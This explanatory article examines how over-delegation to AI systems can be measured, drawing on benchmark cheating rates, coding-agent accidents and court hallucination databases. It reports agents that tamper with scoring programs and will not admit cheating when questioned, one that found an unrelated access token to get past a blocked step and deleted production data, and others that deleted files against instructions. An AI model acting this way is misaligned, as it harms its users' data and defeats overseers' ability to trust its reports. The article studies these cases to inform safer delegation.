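# Measuring how often people over-delegate to AI systems

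## What over-delegation is and what a rate of it would measure

People delegate to an AI system when they let it act for them, or use what it produces, instead of doing the work themselves. The system may be a chatbot that drafts letters, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software for its user) or a car that steers itself on the motorway. Over-delegation means giving the system more freedom, or checking its work less, than its reliability and the stakes justify. Under-delegation means withholding work or freedom that the system could safely be given.

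Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe and cooks it has delegated sensibly. A parent who asks a chatbot how much medicine to give a small child, and measures out the dose without checking the label, has over-delegated. A student who transcribes an hour-long recorded interview by hand, when speech-recognition software would have made only a few harmless errors, has under-delegated.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the two errors to a 1997 typology in automation research by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues also stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A person with a deadline may distrust a system and rely on it anyway, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure how often people over-delegate.

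### The standard behind "over"

Calling any of this "too much" takes a standard, and the standard has to weigh how often the system errs, how bad an error would be and what a check costs. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines*, a mathematical model of AI agents that pass work down a line, puts the trade-off into one inequality. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares each level of checking with the next one up. The more thorough level pays for itself as long as

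κ₂ − κ₁ ≤ λ (1 − g) μ (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

The left side is the extra cost of the better check. On the right side, λ is the loss from an error, μ is the chance that the incoming work is already wrong, and ρ₂ − ρ₁ is the extra share of those errors that the better check stops. The term g is the chance that the agent spoils the work at this step, which no check on the incoming work can prevent. For a person reviewing a finished answer, g drops out, and checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss from an error times the chance of an error times the catch rate (the share of the AI's mistakes that the checker stops).

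Checking is not always enough, though. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an AI agent that can act on a stored piece of information, verify it first, or hold back. When the possible loss from acting on wrong information is small, verifying wastes money because the agent should act whatever the result. In a middle range, a check is worthwhile if it is cheap enough. Above a certain loss, the agent should hold back, because even information that passes an imperfect check is too risky to use. That threshold equals the cost of holding back divided by the chance that an item that passed is still wrong. If holding back costs $10 and one in a hundred passed items is wrong, the threshold is a loss of $1,000. So a person can check an AI's work conscientiously and still over-delegate by handing over a job that the available check cannot make safe.

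The error rate in these formulas varies widely between AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan opened in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked last at 62.8%. Cheating covers tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

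A user choosing a permission setting can have the agent ask for approval before each action (a permission prompt) or let it run in auto-approve mode without asking. In an invented example, a cheat costs $100 to put right, answering the prompts takes $5 worth of the user's time per run, and the user would catch every cheat. The prompts are then worth having if the agent cheats in more than 5% of runs. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the expected loss from auto-approving is 80 cents a run, so auto-approve is the reasonable setting. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the expected loss is $62.80 a run, so auto-approve is careless. If a cheat cost $1,000 to put right, auto-approve would be careless with GPT-6.2 Astra too, because the expected loss would be $8 a run.

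For some models, the data can't show whether the cheating rate is above or below the 5% line. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes 5%.

The rate also depends on the conditions the model works in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' submissions was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A user who chose a permission setting based on the 33% figure would greatly underestimate cheating in a team of agents that share their work. Asking agents whether they cheated doesn't help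 much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when questioned.

Over-delegation is therefore different from blameworthy delegation. The standard depends on a system's actual reliability in a given setting, which users mostly have to guess. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of a multi-step agent, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to stop verifying. Such users over-delegate, but the fault may lie with whoever wrote the message. The paper also shows how hard the standard is to specify, because its model accounts only for time and leaves money, risk and compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to later research.

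### Did the person check, or did harm follow?

Researchers can measure over-delegation by process, recording whether the person checked the AI's work, or by outcome, recording whether harm followed. Outcomes are usually easier to find, but they are a poor guide to how people behaved.

People can over-delegate without being harmed. If a user runs Gemini 3.8 Flash on auto-approve at the invented prices above, 37% of the runs will be clean at Gray Swan's rate, but the user is just as careless in those runs as in the other 63%. Similarly, the parent who skipped the medicine label over-delegated even if the chatbot gave the right dose, because they decided to skip it before anyone could know the dose was right. People can also be harmed without over-delegating, as when someone auto-approves GPT-6.2 Astra on a low-stakes task and it cheats, which it rarely does.

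*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) names the two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a recommendation that turns out to be correct or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. The paper calls this definition problematic because the same behavior can get different grades depending on luck. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when a person defers to an AI whose expected performance is better than their own. This is much closer to the idea of over-delegation, but it misses cases where an AI outperforms its user on average and still makes serious mistakes that a ten-second check would catch.

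Process measures show how much a person handed over, but not whether it was too much. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded the keystrokes and screens of 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools. For each step in which the AI helped, they estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is the fraction of steps saved, (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *n* is the number of steps the work took with the tool and *m* is the estimated number without it. Developers with one hour for the task averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308, so time pressure led developers to hand more of the work to the AI. Neither the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept nor their own reports of mental effort reliably distinguished the two groups.

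Padmakumar and colleagues say that whether a score of 0.451 is too high depends on what the user is trying to achieve. They took understanding the finished code as the goal and found that higher scores generally went with poorer understanding. But one cluster of developers, who had been using the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks, offloaded a good deal and still understood their code well. A cut-off based on the score alone would have counted them as over-delegators.

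### The laboratory's narrower term

Most experiments avoid these difficulties by measuring something narrower called over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect advice. The matching error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The experimenter knows the right answer, so can sort each trial into one of eight categories by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong.

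Researchers do not agree on what goes in every box. If the person was wrong, the AI was wrong and the person stayed wrong, the older convention counts over-reliance. The newer one counts nothing, because the person may have ignored the AI completely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the newer line and holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the restriction into its definition, where the level of reliance is the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation given that a human recommendation differs from it:

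γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ ]

The clean design's great advantage is that it gives exact denominators, but it can miss inattention that does no harm. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants relied appropriately, meaning that they accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice, in 61.8% of trials with the plainest form of advice and 66.9% with the richest. A participant who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%, which is higher than the average of every group in the experiment. Separate figures for over-reliance would expose this participant, who accepts all the wrong advice, but they would still leave out the other three-quarters of the trials, where the same inattention did no harm because the advice was right.

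The laboratory measure, accepting incorrect advice, also applies only when a system gives advice. A user who gives a coding agent full access to a computer has not accepted any particular answer, and may never see most of what the agent does. The measure also doesn't account for the stakes or for how much effort checking takes, and in 20 of the 22 studies the participants were lay people or crowd workers with little to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues use a wider definition that includes delegating to a system when such delegation is undesirable. But they still treat over-reliance as something that produces measurable failures, and over-delegation need not produce any.

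### What to count, and out of what

A base rate is the number of times something happens divided by the number of occasions on which it could have happened. The choice of occasion can change the figure greatly. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is per run. If runs were independent and resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, a user who started 100 of them would have a 55% chance of at least one cheat (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

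Over-delegation has the same problem. A rate per action suits coding agents, where researchers can count approvals per permission prompt, but an agent may take hundreds of trivial actions for every dangerous one. A rate per session doesn't show how many lapses each session contained. A rate per user gives someone who tried a chatbot once the same weight as someone who uses it all day. A rate per document counts a brief with one false reference the same as a brief with twenty, and a rate per mile counts a mile on an empty motorway the same as a mile on a crowded one. No one of these units is the correct one, but problems arise when someone compares rates measured in different units.

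A further difficulty is that very few cases reach anybody's records. A person uses an AI system; the result goes unchecked; it contains an error; the error has an effect; someone notices; someone records it. Each step has a probability that depends on the steps before it, and the recorded rate is their product:

P(record | use) = P(unchecked | use) × P(error | unchecked) × P(effect | unchecked error) × P(noticed | effect) × P(recorded | noticed)

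The error rate among unchecked results can differ from the system's overall error rate. It will be lower, for instance, if people skip the check mainly on easy tasks. The formula also treats each result as either checked or unchecked, though much real checking is a quick glance.

Here is an invented example. An insurance office sends 10,000 letters a year that an AI system drafted.

| Step | Share that goes on (invented) | Letters left |
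|---|---|---|
| Staff send the letter unread | 40% | 4,000 |
| The letter contains an error | 5% | 200 |
| The error affects a customer | 30% | 60 |
| Someone notices | 50% | 30 |
| Someone enters it in the complaints register | 20% | 6 |

The register shows six cases in 10,000 letters, or 0.06%, while staff skipped the check on 40% of letters. Neither figure is the rate of over-delegation. If 3,000 of the 4,000 unread letters were appointment reminders, in which a mistake does little harm, then staff over-delegated in at most 1,000 letters, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of real cases that someone notices and records. It is 10% if a case is an error that affected a customer (6 of 60) and 0.15% if a case is an unread letter (6 of 4,000).

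We can't work backward from the register to the number of letters sent unread without the numbers in between. Suppose the office buys a better system the next year that makes errors half as often. If the staff relax and send 8,000 letters unread, the register will again show six cases.

Real records carry the same uncertainty. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search transcripts of AI agents for cheating on benchmarks, and people confirmed each hit. The tool could have missed some cases, so NIST presents its figures as detections, not as the rate at which any model cheats. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts, under the label "Reports, not verified events". By the site's own grading, 41% of the reported incidents did no real damage and 3.4% were severe.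 The site has no count of how many times people used an agent, so these figures can't show whether such failures are very common or very rare. The same is true of lists of court cases with invented citations.

The denominator in Ibrahim and colleagues' chart of over-reliance from 2015 to 2025 is also made up of incidents. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and calculated the share that involved people relying on AI without adequate checking. That share would rise if people began to check less, but also if reports of other incidents, such as deepfakes, fell.

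## Case reports: what well-known accidents can and cannot show

A few of the stories in incident lists have become famous. On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. About an hour later, the agent had deleted a different site he ran, an online course platform, along with two and a half years of students' homework.

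Grigorev's own account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a "state file" listing what already exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the state file from his old computer and didn't see the agent load it. The agent then wrote that it would be "cleaner and simpler" to destroy the resources through Terraform. That sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead. But the state file now in use listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted that too, including its database and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it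 24 hours later.

This is a clear case of over-delegation. The possible loss was large, and reading Terraform's plan before running it would have taken a few minutes. Grigorev blames himself for over-relying on the agent. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

A second accident is harder to classify. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, in April 2026 a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when a password mismatch stopped it. The agent searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database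 and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and writes that he had no idea it could delete anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replying that Railway did offer narrower tokens but conceding that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

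The agent had more freedom than its reliability justified, but Crane did not knowingly give it that freedom. One researcher might classify the case as over-delegation and another as bad design by Railway. Anyone who uses case reports to count instances of over-delegation has to make many such judgments.

### Why a few accidents come to stand for the whole

Fortune (2026) opened a general article on the errors of AI coding tools with Grigorev's story. People naturally infer trends from memorable cases. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

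In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. People in a separate group, who wrote down as many names as they could, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

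A database lost in nine seconds is easy to remember, like a famous name, so such accidents can seem more common than they are. Newsletters rarely report that an agent renamed some files correctly. Tversky and Kahneman mention a similar effect among people who see an overturned car, which makes an accident seem more likely for a while.

Accidents probably seem more common than they are because they are easy to recall. That doesn't mean over-delegation is rarer than people think. When someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, there is no accident to remember, so most over-delegation may be as forgettable as most good delegation.

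### A collection of 290 reports

One remedy is to gather many cases instead of remembering a few. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. ("YOLO mode" is slang for auto-approve mode.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The collection covers 13 products and leaves out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

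The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, in which nobody had demonstrated any harm. The list can therefore include both accidents, such as a wiped hard drive, and complaints, such as one about an agent that keeps asking for permission it already has.

The researchers read 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labeled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went. A report could have several causes. The AI model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the software that connects the model to the computer in 218, and the user's review in 105. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of those 105 and uninformative permission prompts in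 31, so at least six involved both.

The collection shows clearly how things go wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another user reported that the Codex agent's prompt displayed only the first of several linked commands, so anyone who clicked "yes" also approved commands they couldn't see. Even a prompt that displays the whole command may not help, because approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever the script contains.

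A single case is also enough to prove that something can happen. In both Grigorev's and Crane's accidents, the backups were lost along with the database, so automatic backups don't guarantee that it is safe to leave an agent alone. Engineers can act on this without knowing how often it happens. Railway changed its interface after one accident. Zhong and colleagues used their findings to build a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo its own work. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it.

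But 80 out of 290, or 28%, is a share of trouble reports, not a rate of over-delegation. The figure would be the same whether auto-approval had gone smoothly in a million other sessions or in none.

A count of auto-approvals is also the wrong numerator. It can include sensible choices, such as auto-approving an agent's work in a disposable test folder, and cases where the user never chose auto-approval. One report describes an editor extension that silently approved every command although the settings required a prompt. The count misses people who leave the prompts on and ignore them, like the user in another report who approved one deletion of configuration files after another without reading. In some of the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, the user did look but couldn't tell what the command would do. Even then, it may be over-delegation to keep approving commands one can't understand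 on a machine full of important files.

### Comparing accidents with ordinary sessions

Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who notes that nearly all the suicidal patients they can remember were severely depressed, and concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. The clinician has forgotten the majority of depressed patients, who never made an attempt. Anyone who concludes from accident reports that auto-approval is dangerous makes the same mistake, because they have left out the auto-approved sessions that ended without an accident.

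Epidemiologists handle this problem with case-control studies. They compare how common a suspected cause is among people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls). Researchers can do the same with coding sessions. Suppose that developers run 100,000 sessions, a quarter of them on auto-approve, and that accidents happen in 2 of every 1,000 auto-approved sessions and 1 of every 1,000 sessions that ask for approval. There would then be 50 accidents with auto-approve and 75 without.

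Auto-approval doubles the risk of an accident, even though it is present in only 40% of these accidents. A researcher couldn't discover this from the 125 accident reports alone, but could by comparing them with a random sample of ordinary sessions. The odds of auto-approval are 50 to 75 among accidents and 25 to 75 among ordinary sessions. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that auto-approval is equally common in both groups.

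The same calculation can be done with real figures. For the cases, the figure is 80 of the 290 reports. For the controls, it is the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed, as reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| | Auto-approval | No auto-approval | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of file misuse | 80 | 210 | 0.381 |
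| Ordinary sessions, per 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.333 |

Odds ratio = (80 / 210) ÷ (25 / 75) ≈ 1.14

At face value, auto-approval is barely more common in the reports than in ordinary use. How risky the 28% figure makes it look therefore depends heavily on the rate in ordinary sessions, which the reports alone don't provide. With the same 80 reports, auto-approval would look very dangerous if only 5% of ordinary sessions ran without prompts (an odds ratio of 7.2) and protective if half of them did (0.38).

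However, 1.14 is too unreliable to quote as a finding. The 25% figure covers only Claude Code, which accounts for just 97 of the 290 reports. The reports end in March 2026 and Anthropic published its figure in August, so habits may have changed in between. Even if both sources had covered the same product and period, and the reports were a random sample of accidents, chance alone would leave a 95% confidence interval from about 0.88 to 1.48.

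The definitions also differ. Anthropic's figure counts sessions that *start* with prompts bypassed, not those in which the user turns the prompts off partway through. If 40% of ordinary sessions involved auto-approval at some point, the odds ratio would fall to 0.57. Zhong and colleagues labeled auto-approval as a *cause*. A proper case-control study would record which mode was on in every accident, whether or not it seemed to matter, and record it the same way for the controls.

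The odds ratio also depends on which reports count as accidents. Calculated from only the 158 reports with confirmed harm, it would be about 3.1 if those included all 80 auto-approval reports, but 0.7 if they included only 30 of them.

A better study would compare accidents with ordinary sessions from the same product in the same month, matched by type of task. Matching matters because people may use auto-approve mostly for long jobs, which give an agent more chances to break something whatever the setting. Even then, the result would be a relative risk. In the invented example, the odds ratio would still be about 2 if accidents were ten times as frequent in both groups. The ratio also would not show how many users over-delegate, because an afternoon without interruptions may be worth a doubled risk of a trivial accident.

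### Public incident databases

General incident databases cover far more than coding agents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and files press articles as "reports" under the incident they describe. For example, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) is filed under a July 2025 incident in which, according to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, Replit's coding agent deleted a database despite instructions not to change any code without permission. One incident can have several reports, so counting reports instead of incidents partly measures press coverage.

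The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses an AI system to write its summaries, covers both accidents from the start of this section. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data" through overreliance and insufficient safeguards. According to its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Crane's company suffered significant data loss after the agent misinterpreted a routine task. But Grigorev got his database back within a day, and Railway recovered Crane's, so a researcher who counted permanent losses from the summaries would record two when there were none.

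A database's contents also depend on who was looking for incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assembles 199 incidents involving AI agents. In 72, the agent caused harm in real use; 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product, 28 come from developers' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns against agents. The largest single class, with 27 incidents, is prompt injection against coding agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Researchers like to demonstrate this attack, but most of the harm in real use came from the agents' own decisions. Another 27 incidents involve "unchecked authority", in which an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. That category is close to over-delegation, but 27 out of 199 has the same defect as 80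 out of 290.

Other cases never become public. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and in another an agent tried to alter a live database. To test its automatic screening, Anthropic also collected real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The set contains only 52 because, Anthropic explains, each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. A case reaches a public database only if all of that happens and someone also publishes the story.

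## Court filings: caught cases against all AI-assisted filings

Courts leave a fuller record than coding sessions do. A judge who notices that a brief cites a nonexistent case often writes about it in a decision that the public can read.

Over-delegation is also easier to define in court filings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free online tool that shows whether a cited case exists. Suppose that looking up the citations in a brief takes half an hour, worth $150, and that one AI-drafted brief in ten contains a hallucinated citation (a reference that the AI invented or garbled). If the check catches all of them, it is worth doing when a hallucinated citation does more than $1,500 of damage to the client, the opponent and the court combined. That is a small amount in a lawsuit, so people who file an AI's citations without looking them up have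 nearly always over-delegated. This includes people without lawyers who don't know that chatbots invent cases, because people can over-delegate without being at fault.

### The list of caught cases

The main source of cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. Its best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In a more ordinary case, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), fined a lawyer $2,500 because she had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief,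 hadn't checked the result and wasn't forthcoming when the court asked about it.

A decision qualifies for the database if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database doesn't cover fake citations that no court wrote about.

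The database listed 2,184 cases when Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, including 885 (59%) involving people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23.

Most entries don't end in a penalty, so counting only sanctions would miss most of the cases that courts caught. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, 116 (20%) record a professional sanction and 158 (27%) record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Even if no entry has both, fewer than half have either. Judges may be even more lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges weren't imposing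 big fines on them. Of 50 decisions from January 2026 in Charlotin's database, 21 ended in a warning, 9 have no recorded outcome and 5 ended in a fine or an order to pay costs.

The list may also include a few mistakes that AI didn't make. In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and lawyers made citation errors long before chatbots existed.

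Recorded cases fell during 2026, which suggests that the problem is shrinking, but some of the fall may come from delays in adding cases to the database. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Subtracting these from the November 2026 total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But at the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. So about 230 of the older cases, roughly a quarter, were added after 2025 ended, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

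Charlotin told Robert that the fall in caught cases is largely due to better AI models and tools. If so, people may be checking citations no more than before. Caught cases would fall even if everyone kept filing citations unread, because fewer of them would be fake.

### Do small firms over-delegate more, or get caught more?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyzed 114 US cases from the database in which a lawyer's filing contained the suspect material. The court orders date from June 2023 to October 2025 and involve 129 firms and public offices, counting each once per case. Solo practitioners made up 65 of the 129 (50.4%), and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers made up another 51 (39.5%). Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which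 involved ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case of misplaced reliance is a solo or small-firm lawyer using ChatGPT for a plaintiff.

That may be true of the lawyers who get caught. But to conclude that small-firm lawyers over-delegate more often than others, we would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs each group files. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so lawyers from those practices would make up a large share of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, also add to the small-firm total by appearing in more than one case, and one of them, a family lawyer, appears in four.

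Some groups may also be more likely to get caught than others. In a hypothetical example, small-firm lawyers and large-firm lawyers each file 10,000 unchecked AI-drafted briefs. Judges flag 90 of the small-firm briefs and 10 of the large-firm briefs in written decisions. Small firms then account for 90% of the caught cases, although both groups skipped the check equally often.

The database can't include a mistake that no judge wrote about, so a firm can avoid being listed by fixing the mistake quietly. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), an article from a company that sells software to law firms, describes a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in her opponent's brief and told him privately instead of telling the court. He threatened her with sanctions, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations corrected. Large firms may have more people who can catch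 and fix mistakes in time, but they don't always succeed. Clio mentions that someone recently found hallucinated citations in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York.

Small firms may well check less. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited research subscription, and a solo practitioner has no junior colleague to read the cases. But there may be few large firms among the 114 cases either because they catch errors before filing, which avoids over-delegation, or because they correct errors after filing, which only keeps them out of the record. The cases can't show which explanation is right.

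### How many filings contain AI-written text

To turn caught cases into a rate, researchers need the number of AI-assisted filings (court documents drafted at least partly with generative AI). No court keeps that number, but two studies estimate it from the text of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly sampled 1,600 complaints from US federal civil cases, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. For each one, they picked a random day, then a random case from that day, and took the first document in the file. They flagged a complaint if Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, found any sign of AI writing. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. After that, the flagged share rose every year, from 1.0% of the complaints from 2023 to 18.0% of those from early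 2026.

A detector can miss AI text and can flag human text, so the flagged share isn't exactly the true share. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and they often correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Let π be the true share of complaints with AI text, *s* the share of those that the detector flags (its sensitivity) and *f* the share of human-written complaints that it flags by mistake. The flagged share *p* is then made up of correct flags and false ones:

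*p* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The single false flag in 800 older complaints gives *f* = 0.00125. For the sensitivity, Shah and Levy cite an evaluation in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written texts. At the worse end of that range, *s* = 0.962, and the estimate for early 2026 is

π = (0.18 − 0.00125) / (0.962 − 0.00125) ≈ 18.6%

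The correction is tiny if the detector works as well on complaints as it did in that evaluation, but it may not. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the evaluation didn't use legal documents, and cites research in which other detectors became much less accurate when someone had paraphrased the AI's text or mixed it with their own. People who draft a complaint with a chatbot may do both. The table therefore adds a column for a detector that misses half of the complaints with AI text.

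| Year | Complaints flagged, out of 200 | Share flagged | Corrected share if the detector finds 96.2% | Corrected share if it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 2025 | 21 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| Early 2026 | 36 | 18.0% | 18.6% | 35.8% |

Georgetown Law also warns that detectors tend to flag the writing of non-native English speakers. If they file more complaints now than before 2023, the one false flag in 800 could understate the current error rate. But a false-flag rate five times as high would lower the first estimate for 2026 only from 18.6% to 18.2%. Chance matters more, because with only 200 complaints a year, the 95% confidence interval around the 18.0% runs from about 13% to 24%.

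The sample also overrepresents people with lawyers. It comes from an archive of documents uploaded by attorneys, journalists and legal researchers, who upload fewer from cases where someone has no lawyer. If people without lawyers use AI more, as Shah and Levy think possible, the true share across all federal complaints is higher than in the sample.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked only at people representing themselves, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and cases classed as "other statutory". It scored each complaint on three features associated with AI writing, rather than using a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the study subtracted their share from the share after ChatGPT's release. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points among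 complaints that people wrote freely, and 9.8 points when complaints on standard court forms were included.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Cohen-Sasson's figures are averages from ChatGPT's release to September 2025, when AI use was still spreading. Shah and Levy's average for 2023 to 2025 is 5.0%, for a sample that includes many lawyers, so 9.8% for people without lawyers is plausible. The difference could also come from the methods or the types of case.

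Like the raw figure from Pangram, 13.9% is probably too low. Subtracting the old share from the new one removes the false flags but doesn't add the AI-written complaints that the score missed. In the notation above, the net increase equals π(*s* − *f*). If the score flagged 60% of AI-written complaints and 10% of the others (invented figures), the true share would be 13.9% ÷ 0.5, or about 28%. Cohen-Sasson tried other cut-offs for the score and got net increases from 10.3% to 15.4%.

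Neither study measures over-delegation. Someone may have carefully read a complaint full of AI text before filing it, and neither method would detect a person who asked a chatbot for citations and then wrote the document themselves.

### From one in 41,000 to one in 31

Clio uses a much larger denominator, the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. It divides about 955 documented US cases with AI hallucinations by that total and gets one per 41,000 cases. Dividing by the roughly 200 million documents in those cases instead would give about one per 209,000 documents.

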